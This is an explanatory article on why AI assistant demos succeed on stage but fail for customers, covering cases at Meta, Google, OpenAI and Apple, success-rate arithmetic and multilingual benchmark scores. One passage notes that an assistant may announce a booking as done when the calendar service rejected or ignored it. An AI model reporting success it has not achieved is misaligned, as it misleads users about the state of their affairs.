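# Why live AI product demonstrations fail outside curated conditions, and how to test robustness to changes of language and context

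## What can one successful demonstration show?

In a product demonstration, or demo, a company shows a product doing a task, either live or in a recording. Makers of artificial intelligence rely on demos because a written description gives buyers little idea of what the products do. Many of these products are assistants built on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge quantities of text how to continue a piece of text. This ability lets it answer questions, translate and send instructions to other software. The company chooses the demo's curated conditions, which are the script, speaker, language, room, device, network and number of attempts. The customer later uses the product with a different voice, in a different room and perhaps in a different language.

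One genuine success on stage proves that the product can do the task. The product could still fail on almost every other attempt, and the success is very weak evidence of how it would perform in any language or room that the presenter left out.

### How a voice assistant works, and where it breaks

Suppose someone asks a kitchen speaker to move a dentist's appointment to Friday. In the design that is easiest to follow, which engineers call a chain or cascade, speech recognition first turns the sound into text. A language model then works out from the text what to do and sends the calendar service a structured request, known as a tool call, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes two alternatives. A single model can take in the audio directly and answer in speech, or a model that listens and speaks at the same time can run the conversation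 while a separate system does the reasoning.

Things can go wrong before the assistant has recognised a word. Xu, Xu and colleagues point out in *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, that the software that cleans up the sound has little to do when one person is talking close to the microphone. Echo, a second voice or the assistant's own playback makes its job much harder. The assistant also has to work out whether the person was talking to it and whether they have finished. If someone hesitates before saying "Friday", the assistant may take the pause as the end of the request and miss the day.

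Some speech recognition errors matter much more than others. Xu and colleagues note that one wrong name or number can change the whole operation, even when every other word is right. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) addresses the same concern. The study converted written Korean questions into synthetic speech, added noise, transcribed the audio with speech recognition, and gave the transcripts to language models along with the passage that held the answer. In the noisy conditions, a model that processed the audio directly did better than a combination of speech recognition and a roughly matched language model.

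That result does not settle which design is more robust. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), which also matched the language models in both designs, found that chains performed better in background noise. The two papers tested different systems, and synthetic voices are a poor substitute for people speaking in kitchens. Direct audio also produces its own errors. In an example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), the model identified the type of request correctly but replaced "rap" with "rock".

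Even when the model makes a well-formed tool call, the service it calls can fail. A calendar may reject the call, or accept it without changing anything, and the assistant may still announce success. OpenAI therefore tells developers of a booking assistant to check which appointment the system saved as well as listen to the spoken confirmation, but a demonstration's audience usually hears only the confirmation.

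The model in a demonstration may be weaker than the viewer supposes, because one brand name can cover models of very different strength. The software developer Simon Willison observed that ChatGPT's voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, and concluded that it ran on a model from the GPT-4o generation, well behind OpenAI's paid coding product. A model's stated cutoff is unreliable evidence, and OpenAI may have changed the model since.

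A customer's conditions can differ from those on stage in language or context. A language shift is a change in the language, dialect, script or mix of languages that the user speaks or writes, such as a change from American English to Hindi or to a sentence that mixes Hindi and English. A context shift is a change in place, culture, device, noise, network, connected services or type of user. Robustness is how well a product maintains its performance when conditions like these change but the task stays the same.

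*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness by running a set of tasks under baseline conditions, then again with something altered, such as a rephrased instruction, a reordered data field or a service that times out. The score is the altered success rate divided by the baseline rate, capped at 1. A hypothetical assistant that completes 90% of requests in English and 63% in Hindi would score 0.7. The baseline rate should be reported with the score, because an assistant that drops from 30% to 27% scores 0.9 but completes fewer requests in both languages. Across 15 models and two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. A successful demonstration of a new ability is therefore weak evidence that the product will be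 more reliable in everyday use.

A demonstrated feature has an availability gap where the company does not offer it in the user's country or language. It has a performance gap where the company does offer it, but it works worse for the user than it did on stage or in the reference language. Apple's launch event of September 2026 produced an availability gap. Origo's live coverage for Hungarian readers, *Bemutatja első hajlítható iPhone-ját az Apple* (2026), remarked that the new AI abilities of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, had little relevance for them because Siri AI lacked Hungarian. Asking in English would not have helped Hungarians with iPhones, because Apple (2026) had already announced that it had no timeline for Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, after what it described as the European Commission's rejection of all its proposals. Nobody can measure how well a feature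 works for these users until they have access to it.

### What a presenter can fix in advance

The script gives the presenter the most control, because whoever writes the questions can rehearse them and quietly drop any that fail. Staff who have practised with the product know how to phrase a request and when to pause, and the company can choose a speaker whose accent the recogniser handles well. Staff can place props where the camera sees them best. The demo account can have a tidy calendar and only one contact called Anna, while a real phone might have four. Engineers can reserve a network for the stage. If the demonstration is recorded, the company can also repeat a take until it works and cut the waiting time.

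Google used several of these controls at CES 2025, the consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas, when it showed how its language model, Gemini, would improve the assistant in its home speakers and displays. Engadget's *Gemini AI smarts are coming to Google Home* describes the session. In a mock kitchen, a Google representative asked what to cook with chicken and spinach and got recipe ideas. He asked for the song from *Wicked* in which the characters dance in a library, and the display named it, then played it after a further prompt. When he asked what had happened to the cookies on the counter, the display showed camera footage of a dog walking into a kitchen, taking a cookie and running off.

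Google had recorded the dog in advance. It had also set both devices to respond only to its representative's voice, so the reporter could not ask their own questions. TechRadar's *I got a sneak peek of 5 great new AI features* gives a second eyewitness account of the cookie question, from a demo with Vincent Lacey, a Google product manager.

Using a stored clip was fairly reasonable, since home cameras store clips and the demonstration was of a feature that searches them. But Google chose the clip, including its lighting and camera angle, and an onlooker couldn't tell how many other clips the software had to search. The answer was also slightly wrong. Asked where the cookies had gone, the assistant said, according to Engadget, "A dog jumped on the counter and looked at the cookies", but the footage showed the dog stealing them. The reporter rated this possibly the most impressive trick of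 the session, which suggests how easily an audience can miss a small error in an answer when the accompanying footage is good.

Apple went further and has relied on wholly pre-recorded presentations at its annual developer conference, WWDC, since 2020, according to MacRumors' *WWDC 2026 Keynote Marked a Major Departure From Previous Years* (2026). AppleInsider saw an advantage in this when it covered the launch of the Vision Pro headset, because someone on a live stage can forget to charge the battery, whereas Apple had practised everything under controlled conditions. The drawback became clear with the 2024 keynote, in which Apple showed a more personal Siri that could work out when a user's mother's flight would land. MacRumors recalls that Apple let nobody at the event try it, and that the news site The Information later reported that the segment was a concept video, not a working demo.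 In an opinion piece for 9to5Mac, Ryan Christoffel partly blamed the format because heavy editing makes an unfinished feature easy to present, though he granted that a company can fake a live demo as well.

### The arithmetic of takes, steps and streaks

The success rate *p* is the share of independent attempts at a task that succeed. If *p* stays constant and attempts don't influence one another, the chance that at least one of *k* takes succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An assistant that works 60% of the time therefore has a 99% chance (1 − 0.4^5) of producing at least one good take in five. Even an assistant with a 10% success rate produces a usable clip 41% of the time in five takes and 88% of the time in twenty.

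An assistant that rarely fails at any single step can still often fail at a long task. Moving an appointment involves hearing the request, finding the right entry, checking Friday, writing the change and so on. If a task has ten steps, each step works 95% of the time and any failed step ruins the task, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. The assistant's makers would still have about a 99% chance of filming at least one flawless run in five takes. This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that mistakes can't be repaired. In practice, a noisy room can spoil several steps together, and an assistant that asks "this Friday or next?" can repair a mistake. To reach 95% on the whole task without any repair, each of the ten steps would have to work about 99.5% of the time.

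*AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps), warns against calling an agent ready after one successful run. It estimates the chance that an agent will succeed in all of *k* runs. For an agent with 8 successes in 10 trials and *k* = 8, the estimate is 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible sets of eight trials contains no failure. That estimate comes from a very small sample, and an agent whose true success rate is 80% would succeed in eight independent runs 17% of the time (0.8^8). Both figures are far below the 80% single-run rate that a product manager might quote.

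A viewer has the reverse problem of inferring an unknown success rate from the successes shown. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in *n* attempts is *p*^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/*n*). At any lower rate, *n* successes in a row would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Successes in a row, no failures | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
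|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | just above 95% |
| 299 | just above 99% |

A single success rules out very little. The 5% bound in the top row assumes that the audience saw the only attempt. If the company made up to five attempts and showed one that worked, the bound falls to about 1%. A viewer who does not know how many attempts were allowed cannot compute a bound.

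A long streak of successes doesn't establish reliability under other conditions either. The formula assumes that the attempts are a random sample of the use being assessed. Fifty-nine successes with one rehearsed sentence, from one speaker in one quiet kitchen, support a success rate above 95% only for that sentence, speaker and kitchen. An assistant could produce that streak and still succeed only 40% of the time in Hindi beside a running tap. No statistical correction can extend the 95% figure to those conditions without attempts in Hindi beside a tap, or a good argument that neither the language nor the water matters. Such arguments are hard to make for speech because, as Xu and colleagues stress, reported error rates depend heavily on the subject matter, accents and noise in the test set. A company that wanted the 95% bound for each of twenty combinations of language and setting would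 need 59 straight successes in every one, or 1,180 in all.

Attempts may also not be independent. If a calendar service goes down for an afternoon, every attempt that afternoon fails, and no one could have predicted the outage from a streak of successes the day before.

### What demonstrations are good for

Demos still have value because one honest example is enough to refute someone who doubts that software can search home video by spoken question. Statistics about kitchens are irrelevant to that question. Such demos sometimes become products. Google's help page *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* covers written descriptions of camera events, such as a dog digging in the garden, which are now available to eligible users.

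Andrej Karpathy, who led the self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, often talks about how long it can take to turn a demo into a product. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled a perfect drive around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014. He thought the product was very close, but it took many more years. Karpathy calls this the "demo-to-product gap" and the work of closing it a "march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%, and so on) takes the same amount of effort. For a service with a million requests a day, going from 90% to 99.9% cuts daily failures from 100,000 to 1,000.

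Karpathy's claim that every nine of reliability takes the same amount of work is one engineer's impression rather than a law. He limits it to work in which failure has serious consequences. An assistant that cancels the wrong flight is closer to that case than a speaker that plays the wrong song, which wastes only a few seconds. Karpathy says he is "very unimpressed by demos", but he grants in the same answer that "Demos are encouraging".

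A successful live demo is stronger evidence than a recorded one. If one assistant works 90% of the time and another works 30% of the time, a single live success is three times as likely from the better assistant. But if each company can record up to five takes, the better assistant is practically certain to produce a good clip and the worse one has an 83% chance, so a good clip is only 1.2 times as likely from the better assistant. A company's willingness to go live is also weak evidence that its product works, because the company knows roughly how often the product fails and public failures are embarrassing, as they were for Meta, Google and OpenAI.

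A live demonstration can still be curated. When Steve Jobs introduced the iPhone in 2007, Apple kept several phones on stage because the prototypes ran short of memory, and it had rigged the network connection to be more dependable. Pixel Envy's *WWDC Should Again Have Live Demos* recounts this and still defends the event: "But it was real." That seems fair up to a point, because the phone did what the audience saw it do, but the audience learned nothing about how long one phone would keep working.

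Apple has since moved part of the way back to live demonstrations. MacRumors reports that the Siri demos at WWDC in June 2026 appeared to run in real time, with presenters visibly waiting for answers, and that journalists got hands-on demonstrations afterwards. In *A live iPhone launch seems unlikely, but the event could be live-lier*, Lovejoy (2026) thought a return to a fully live iPhone launch was unlikely, and in September Apple said that it had filmed the whole presentation on its new phone, according to Origo. Visible waiting gives viewers some idea of the delay, but it doesn't show how many takes there were. The hands-on sessions may be more useful. Karpathy calls a demo "a bit better" if the viewer can interact with it, and a journalist with an unfamiliar accent and an unplanned question adds two conditions that the company did not choose. Google's voice-locked devices at CES the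 year before had ruled out both conditions.

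## What has gone wrong on stage, and for users in other countries after launch?

Two live demonstrations of Meta's new smart glasses failed at Connect, its annual conference, on 17 September 2025. A voice lock like Google's might have spared Meta some embarrassment. Google had struggled with a live demo of its own glasses that May, and OpenAI had trouble with its new agents in September 2026. Many customers outside the launch countries could not get the product at all for months, and some still can't.

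### The two failures that Meta explained

The first demo showed Live AI, a mode in which the glasses continuously send the assistant what the wearer sees, so the wearer can keep talking without repeating "Hey Meta". According to UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage*, Jack Mancuso, a chef and influencer, started the session in a kitchen on Meta's campus, and the assistant complimented him on his soy sauce and other ingredients. When he asked what to do first to make a Korean-inspired steak sauce, the assistant replied that he had already combined the base ingredients, although he hadn't started. It gave the same answer when he asked again.

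Mancuso suspected the Wi-Fi and handed back to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who also blamed it. Lutz (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg blames bad Wi-Fi after the live demo* that Zuckerberg laughed about spending years on technology only to be caught out by "the Wi-Fi on the day".

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later gave a different cause on Instagram. The venue's loudspeakers had carried Mancuso's command, which started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. Meta had also redirected Live AI traffic to a development server to isolate the demo, but the redirection applied to everyone on the building's access points. "We DDoS'd ourselves", Bosworth said, as quoted in TechRadar's *'We DDoS'd ourselves'*. A DDoS, or distributed denial of service, attack floods a server with traffic from many machines at once. The rehearsal had gone smoothly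 because far fewer people were wearing the glasses, according to Engadget's *Meta CTO explains the cause of its embarrassing smart glasses demo failures*.

Meta had chosen the speaker, the kitchen and the server in advance, but it overlooked the number of smart glasses in the audience. Using a special server as a precaution made the demo more fragile. UploadVR pointed out that voice authentication would have prevented the chain of events. Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri can restrict sensitive commands to a voice they recognise, but Meta AI had no such feature at the time.

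An overload readily explains a slow or missing answer, but it's less clear why it would produce a fluent wrong one, and Bosworth did not explain this. UploadVR suggested that the failing server might have sent stored replies from a rehearsal, or that Meta had partly faked the demo. Another possibility is that the overloaded server passed on too few images and the model guessed. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without Meta's logs, so a model error may have contributed to the cooking demo's failure along with the overload.

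In the second, simpler failure, Zuckerberg could not answer a WhatsApp call from Bosworth. He was wearing a wristband that reads finger gestures and the Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a small screen in one lens. The ringtone played and the notification appeared, but he gave up after four attempts to answer.

Bosworth blamed a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which two processes finish. The display had gone to sleep just as the call notification arrived, and when Zuckerberg woke the display, the software no longer offered him the option to answer. On Bosworth's account, the first call caused all the later failures, so the audience saw one failure. A viewer who assumed the calls were independent could reasonably have concluded that video calling barely worked, because a feature that works 90% of the time would fail four times in a row only once in 10,000 tries.

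Bosworth said Meta had tested video calls "a hundred times" without encountering the bug. That is quite plausible for a timing bug. As a hypothetical example, if the display goes to sleep once in the 30 seconds around a call, and the bug occurs only when the notification arrives within the same tenth of a second, one call in 300 would fail. A team that made 100 test calls would have a 72% chance of never seeing the bug, while customers making 10,000 calls would encounter it about 33 times.

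Bosworth described both incidents as demo failures, not product failures, which fits the first better than the second. No ordinary customer would have sent video to a development server that a whole auditorium was using. But the video-call bug was in the product's software, and customers could have encountered it at home if Meta had not found and fixed it. The glasses went on sale on 30 September, so the failure on stage may have spared early buyers from the bug.

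Bosworth has an obvious interest in blaming the event, and his account rests on his word. He seems unlikely to have invented it, however, because it replaced a convenient excuse about Wi-Fi with mistakes by Meta's own engineers. Some outside evidence also suggests that the features worked, since UploadVR's reporter had used Live AI successfully in the United States and journalists from several outlets had got the video calls to work.

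Asked whether live demos were still a good idea, Bosworth said audiences understand why they do not represent the real world, since people do not usually sit in a room with 2,500 or 3,000 radios running at once. That is a fair defence of the failures, but by the same reasoning a successful demo would not have represented the real world either.

### The failures nobody has explained

Of the stage failures, Google's looks most like a language problem, because the speakers were not using English. At its I/O conference on 20 May 2025, Google showed prototype glasses running Android XR, its software platform for headsets and glasses. Shahram Izadi, who heads the Android XR division, and Nishtha Bhatia, a product manager, spoke to each other in Farsi and Hindi while each pair of glasses was supposed to show the other person's words in English. Engadget's *Google demos Android XR glasses at I/O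 with live language translation* (2025) reports that both pairs worked briefly before the demo went wrong. Márquez's *Google Just Showcased Its New Smart Glasses for the First Time* adds that the translation ran correctly for a few seconds and that the team stopped when it noticed a glitch.

Márquez says Izadi spoke Hindi and Bhatia spoke Farsi, but Engadget's wording suggests the reverse. Engadget's version is more likely, because 9to5Google had described Bhatia speaking Hindi in a demonstration of the same project at a TED talk in April.

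According to a short item in the news digest Inshorts, *Google Live Translation tool's demo fails on stage*, the presenters called the demo "very risky" seconds before it began, and the glasses translated two phrases before they failed. A digest is a weak source for such details, but the two phrases fit the other accounts.

Three days after the event, Google's *Watch how our Android XR glasses work with Gemini* (2025) invited readers to watch the demo but did not mention the fault or its cause. Earlier in the presentation, the assistant had answered a question about a band in a photograph after a slight delay, and Márquez reports that people attributed the delay to the connection. The connection might also have stopped the translation, but the fault could instead have been in speech recognition, the translation model, the switching between two languages or the software that draws text in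 the lens.

Some evidence suggests that the model could handle the languages. In the April demo, the glasses translated a sign into Farsi, and Gemini replied in Hindi when Bhatia spoke to it in Hindi without changing any settings. But Google had chosen those conditions too, and one person speaking to an assistant is easier to handle than two people speaking different languages to each other. An Android Authority reporter who tried the glasses at I/O found that nearly everything from the keynote worked, but did not get to try translation and suspected that it wasn't working well enough yet.

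The I/O demo does not establish whether Farsi or Hindi caused the trouble. To find out, Google would have had to repeat the conversation several times in those languages and in others, such as Spanish and French, with the same people, glasses and network. If the Farsi and Hindi runs had kept failing while the others succeeded, language would have been the likely cause.

OpenAI had problems on stage at DevDay, its developer conference, in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. It was introducing Dots, agents that it describes as always on and that can keep working on a project between conversations. They run on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Holly Li, of OpenAI's product team, asked an agent nicknamed Dottie for an update on the previous night's user testing. According to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026), Dottie acknowledged the request and then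 fell silent for about ten seconds. When Li asked again, the agent replied that it was still checking, and Li joked that it was having a "slow morning".

In *OpenAI presenta a sus agentes Dots entre fallos en vivo*, a report for the Spanish news agency EFE, Yáñez-Richards counts this as an agent failing to carry out its instruction. She also reports that a presenter had to type the instructions for another demo after its voice control failed. Neither account gives a cause for either incident.

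Ten seconds is a long time to wait for an answer to a question, though it would be trivial for an agent that had hours to investigate a software bug. Whether Dottie failed depends partly on how long a user should have to wait, and the audience had no stated limit to judge by. An agent like this may have to search other programs for the information, and OpenAI lets users connect Dots to as many as 4,000 applications, so the model, one of those applications or the network could have caused the delay.

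The voice-control failure sounds like a speech recognition error, but that is a guess, because a muted microphone or a failure to pass the recognised text to the next program would look much the same to the audience. In each case, a presenter would have to use the keyboard instead.

News coverage is also an uneven record of these events. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* described a demo of the agents by a member of the product team without mentioning any trouble. Demos that go well, though, rarely make headlines. At DevDay in 2025, Willison logged a live demonstration in which a voice assistant answered a question about a camera image and switched on stage lights on request, but did very little when the presenter asked for something "fun with the lights". The failure was small, but customers often make requests that vague.

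Companies can avoid failures on stage by showing an edited video instead. In December 2023 Google released a video in which Gemini seemed to chat with someone about the objects and drawings in front of it. Google had given the model still images and written prompts, and had shortened the waits and the answers. Because the prompts were written, the video did not show how the model handled live speech.

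### Gemini for Home reaches Europe

Google released Gemini for Home, the new assistant for its speakers and displays, in October 2025, at first only to some users in the United States. Canada and Mexico followed. It reached sixteen more countries, but still not India, in spring 2026, about six months after the first release and more than a year after the CES demonstration with the dog and the cookie. Android Central's *Gemini for Home is finally expanding to more countries* lists Japan, Australia, New Zealand and thirteen countries in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Austria, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland).

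The assistant gained seven languages at the same time, which brought the list to Danish, Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Norwegian, Spanish and Swedish. The list doesn't include Finnish, even though Finland is one of the listed countries. A family in Tampere could join the programme but would have to speak to the assistant in another language, such as Swedish or English. The two lists have to be read together to find such gaps, because a count of countries or languages hides them.

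Even users with a supported country and language might have to wait, because Google was still running an early access programme that people had to sign up for in the Google Home app. In May a Google executive announced that the company had added capacity and was clearing the waitlists every day, according to Android Authority's *Gemini for Home expansion accelerates as Google clears waitlists daily* (2026).

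TechRadar's *Google Home-användare rapporterar prestandaproblem med Gemini-assistenten under global utrullning* collected complaints from Reddit about the Gemini assistant during its international release. One user waited seven to ten seconds for a lamp to come on. Another said that a routine, which is a set of actions started by one command, had lately taken around ten seconds and could take five minutes at worst. Some users were looking for a way to return to Google Assistant, the older product. The article does not give the users' countries or languages, so the complaints do not show that the assistant worked worse abroad.

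Android Authority's *I just got Gemini on my Google Home and Nest speakers*, by a reviewer in France, is the most detailed account by a named publication. The reviewer complains that Gemini was slow to listen, transcribe and answer. The wrong speaker often picked up a command, and sometimes every speaker in the house listened but none replied. The form of the answers was also unpredictable. When asked about Real Madrid's last match, Gemini gave the score, but when asked the same question about Barcelona, it described a thrilling game before giving the score.

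The reviewer had used the speakers in US English for a decade, so these were not problems with French. The home had good routers and a connection above 500 megabits per second, which makes a slow network less likely but does not rule out delay at Google's end. The speakers had already had problems for months before Gemini arrived, with the wrong one answering and timers never starting. The reviewer thought Gemini had made all this worse, but comparing a single home before and after the switch can't separate the effect of the new model from a decline in the speakers or their software that was already under way.

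The same reviewer found that the product, at least in that house, had become more capable in the same few weeks that it became less dependable. Gemini detected that avocado was already on the shopping list, where the old assistant would have added it again, and it could answer a question about rain on either Saturday or Sunday.

Google said at the time of the expansion that it had cut the delay for common smart home commands, such as turning on the lights, by up to 40%. TechRadar's report dropped the words "up to", which make 40% the maximum reduction. Even the full 40% would only shorten a ten-second delay to six seconds, which is still long, or a one-second delay to 0.6 seconds, a change few people would notice. Google's claim also didn't break the figure down by language or country, so the average delay could have improved while some users saw no change.

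Complaints continued through the summer, and in August TechRadar quoted one user in the headline *‘I just hope this all gets fixed soon’*. At the end of October, Diaz (2026) reported in *Gemini acting funny?* that a large update was meant to fix the struggling assistant. By 25 November, Google had finished rolling out faster responses to common commands and had fixed bugs in follow-up requests and in stopping music, according to *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026). Some users had begun to like the product more. The spring reviews therefore describe an earlier version and are poor evidence of how well the assistant would work for a household in Vienna or Osaka at the end of the year.

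### Siri AI and the two lists

Apple's case is mostly about access. In June 2026 Apple presented Siri AI as an assistant that could search a user's messages, emails and photos and act on what was on the screen. An EU exclusion announced the same day covered iPhones and iPads, but not Macs or the Vision Pro. Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* reported that China would not get Siri AI on any device while Apple worked through regulatory requirements there.

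The Apple Watch shows how confusing such a limit can be. MacRumors' *New Siri AI Features Won't Be Available in EU Later This Year* (2026) listed the watch among the devices that would have Siri AI in the EU. Two days later, InfoCom's *Νέα αντιπαράθεση Apple και ΕΕ για το Siri AI και τον DMA* (2026) explained that Siri AI on the watch needs a paired iPhone that also has it. iPhones in the EU don't, so Siri AI won't work on the watch there either. Apple's October notice listed the watch among the excluded devices.

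Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU law with special rules for very large platforms. It argues that European regulators interpret the law as requiring Apple to give any AI system nearly unlimited access to a user's device. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent that would let rival assistants use the same functions, and offered to introduce it over 18 months. The Commission's spokesman, Ricardo Cardoso, replied that nothing in the law forbids Apple from launching new products in the EU, and that Apple had not developed a compliant solution. The dispute is about access for competitors, and neither side has claimed that Siri AI works badly for Europeans.

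Language was a second barrier. Apple released Siri AI in English on 14 September 2026, according to the schedule in Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*, and added those five languages on 26 October. Tsai (2026), in *Siri AI Adds Languages*, quotes Apple's promise to add Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year. German was in neither group. Apple Intelligence, the wider package of AI features that includes Siri AI, does support German, and *Siri AI fehlt in der EU auch mit iOS 27.2* warns readers not to confuse its language list with Siri AI's.

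From late October, someone in Madrid could therefore talk to Siri AI in Spanish on a Mac but not on an iPhone. Someone in Berlin could use it on a Mac only in one of the other languages. Siri AI was still unavailable on iPhones in the EU in early December, when Actualidad iPhone's *Siri AI* reported on a trial version for the HomePod mini 2, a small speaker. The trial was in English only and covered eight countries: the United States, Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand, Singapore, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

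Apple also excludes children under 13, limits the daily use of some features that depend on its servers, and requires an iPhone 15 Pro or a later model. An English speaker in Texas with a standard iPhone 15 therefore can't use Siri AI, even though it supports their language and country.

Such gaps do close, but slowly. Apple Intelligence was unavailable on EU iPhones, and in every language but English, until spring 2025, according to The Star's *Apple's AI suite expanded to new languages but new Siri still missing* (2025). Korean speakers waited longer for the personal version of Siri. Lautier's *Siri sur iPhone 16* reports that Apple's advertising had pointed to early April 2025, that the feature arrived in October 2026, and that the delay has since become a regulatory case.

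Meta's Live AI had a similar limit when it failed at Connect in September 2025. Meta was offering it only in the United States and Canada, so a viewer in Seoul could not have asked the glasses about the Korean-inspired sauce in the demonstration, even if the feature had been working properly.

Where these assistants are available, users run into conditions that a presenter has already dealt with. In one of Apple's demos in June, a presenter asked Siri for World Cup fixtures, planned a menu, had Siri find in his messages a dessert that somebody had mentioned, and prepared an invitation to a group chat. A Spanish journalist at Xataka tried much the same sequence with Gemini on an Android phone. Gemini suggested a similar menu, but then asked the journalist to connect a calendar and, before it could invite anyone, to grant access to contacts. The journalist was uneasy about handing over that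 data and stopped there, remarking that the demo had not turned out as pretty as Apple's. The model and the language had caused no problems, but Gemini lacked permissions that a presenter can grant before the audience arrives.

English-speaking users of Siri AI have had problems too. In BGR's *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, a reviewer who had used it since the beta launch found that it sometimes went silent after a request. The iPhone tended to answer when the reviewer was speaking to the watch. Visual Intelligence, which identifies objects through the camera, correctly named a Sonos Era 300 speaker, but on a second attempt mistook it for the smaller Era 100, which looks quite different. An assistant can therefore give both right and wrong answers about the same object under nearly identical conditions, with no change of country or language.

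### The cases sorted by cause

The table distinguishes between inferences and explanations that a company or reporter gave. Some cases need two labels, one for the performance gap the user experiences and one for its possible cause, such as a model error or a slow network.

| Case | What happened | Cause | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Connect 2025, cooking | Assistant skipped steps and repeated itself | Overload; perhaps also a model error | Meta gave the overload as the cause; the wrong answer itself remains unexplained |
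| Meta Connect 2025, video call | Wearer could not answer | Bug | Meta named the bug and said it had fixed it |
| Google I/O 2025, photo question | Slight delay | Network | Reported, without technical detail |
| Google I/O 2025, translation | Stopped after a few seconds | Unknown | Google's post did not mention the fault |
| OpenAI DevDay 2026, Dots | Agent stalled for about ten seconds | Unknown | No cause reported |
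| OpenAI DevDay 2026, voice control | Presenter had to type | Possibly a speech error | Reported as a voice-control failure, which could also mean a microphone or software fault |
| Gemini for Home, 2025 to 2026 | Long wait outside North America; no Finnish or Indian release in spring 2026 | Availability gap | Firm, from the lists of countries and languages |
| Gemini for Home, 2026 | Slow replies, wrong speaker answered | Performance gap | User reports; the technical cause is unclear |
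| Siri AI in the EU and China | Missing from EU iPhones, iPads and watches, and from China | Availability gap | Firm; Apple and the Commission dispute who is to blame for the EU restriction |
| Siri AI in German and other languages | Language not offered | Availability gap | Firm, from Apple's lists |
| Siri AI in English | Object misidentified, some requests unanswered | Performance gap, partly model error | One reviewer's account |
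| Meta Live AI, September 2025 | Offered only in the US and Canada | Availability gap | Firm for that date |

The stage failures with known causes were mostly engineering faults, and they don't show that the products work worse in some languages than in others. Both of Meta's failures happened in English, and an overloaded server or a display that goes to sleep at the wrong moment would cause the same problem whatever the user's language or accent. The only failure here that involved other languages, Google's, has no known cause. The claim that AI products work worse in Hindi or Farsi therefore needs different evidence.

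The availability gaps are even weaker evidence about quality. The lack of a German release, for example, doesn't indicate whether Siri AI works well or badly in German. A company may hold back a language because its tests went badly, or because it lacks staff, server capacity or a settlement with a regulator. Apple's EU restriction clearly doesn't depend on language, because Apple allows Spanish on a Mac in Madrid and blocks English on an iPhone in Dublin.

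These reports also don't establish that such products fail "often". A failure rate requires the number of attempts as well as the number of failures, and press coverage includes only some of the failures. Suppose a million homes had Gemini speakers and 1% of them had constant trouble. Those 10,000 households could post complaints on Reddit for months, and the threads would look much the same if half of all homes were affected. The stage incidents don't give a failure rate either, because they made the news for going wrong and nobody has counted the live demos at these and other events that went without trouble.

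The reviewer in France comes closest to giving a rate. The reviewer estimated that the nearest speaker answered two or three of the ten to fifteen commands given on an average day, or about 13% to 30%. That rate would be very poor if accurate, but it is an estimate from memory for one household, where the speakers had already been answering from the wrong room before Gemini arrived.

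## How much worse do language models perform outside English, and why?

Written tests are better evidence of how well a model handles other languages than failed stage demonstrations, because a tester can ask the same questions in each language without interference from a microphone, network or calendar service. On one large multiple-choice exam, leading models of early 2026 scored about two points lower on average in other high-resource languages, which have plenty of digital text for training and testing, than in English. They scored five to nine points lower in low-resource languages, which have little such text. The drop can be far larger when models have to write in a low-resource language instead of choosing an answer.

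### One exam in 42 languages

The most detailed recent figures come from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which Anthropic describes the model's tests and risks. Anthropic tested the model on Global-MMLU, a 42-language version of MMLU, which is an English test of about 14,000 questions on subjects from law to physics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro |
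|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9 | 94.4 | 93.1 |
| Average of 15 high-resource languages | 91.0 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| Average of 14 mid-resource languages | 90.2 | 92.5 | 90.9 |
| Average of 12 low-resource languages | 83.8 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| Nepali | 89.1 | 91.8 | 90.3 |
| Swahili | 87.0 | 90.6 | 88.7 |
| Hausa | 84.1 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| Yoruba | 80.3 | 86.2 | 82.4 |
| Igbo | 76.7 | 88.1 | 85.3 |

Anthropic ran all three models itself, but its own model came last in the low-resource languages, so the comparison is unlikely to be biased in its favour. The gap between languages also looks bigger when measured by mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 got 7% of the questions wrong in English and 23% in Igbo, more than three times as many.

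Hindi and Persian, the languages of Google's interrupted translation demo, are both in the middle group, where Gemini 3 Pro lost only 1.9 points on average. This makes a general weakness in those two languages a less obvious explanation for the interruption, but the model Google used on stage was older and had a different task, so it could still have had that weakness.

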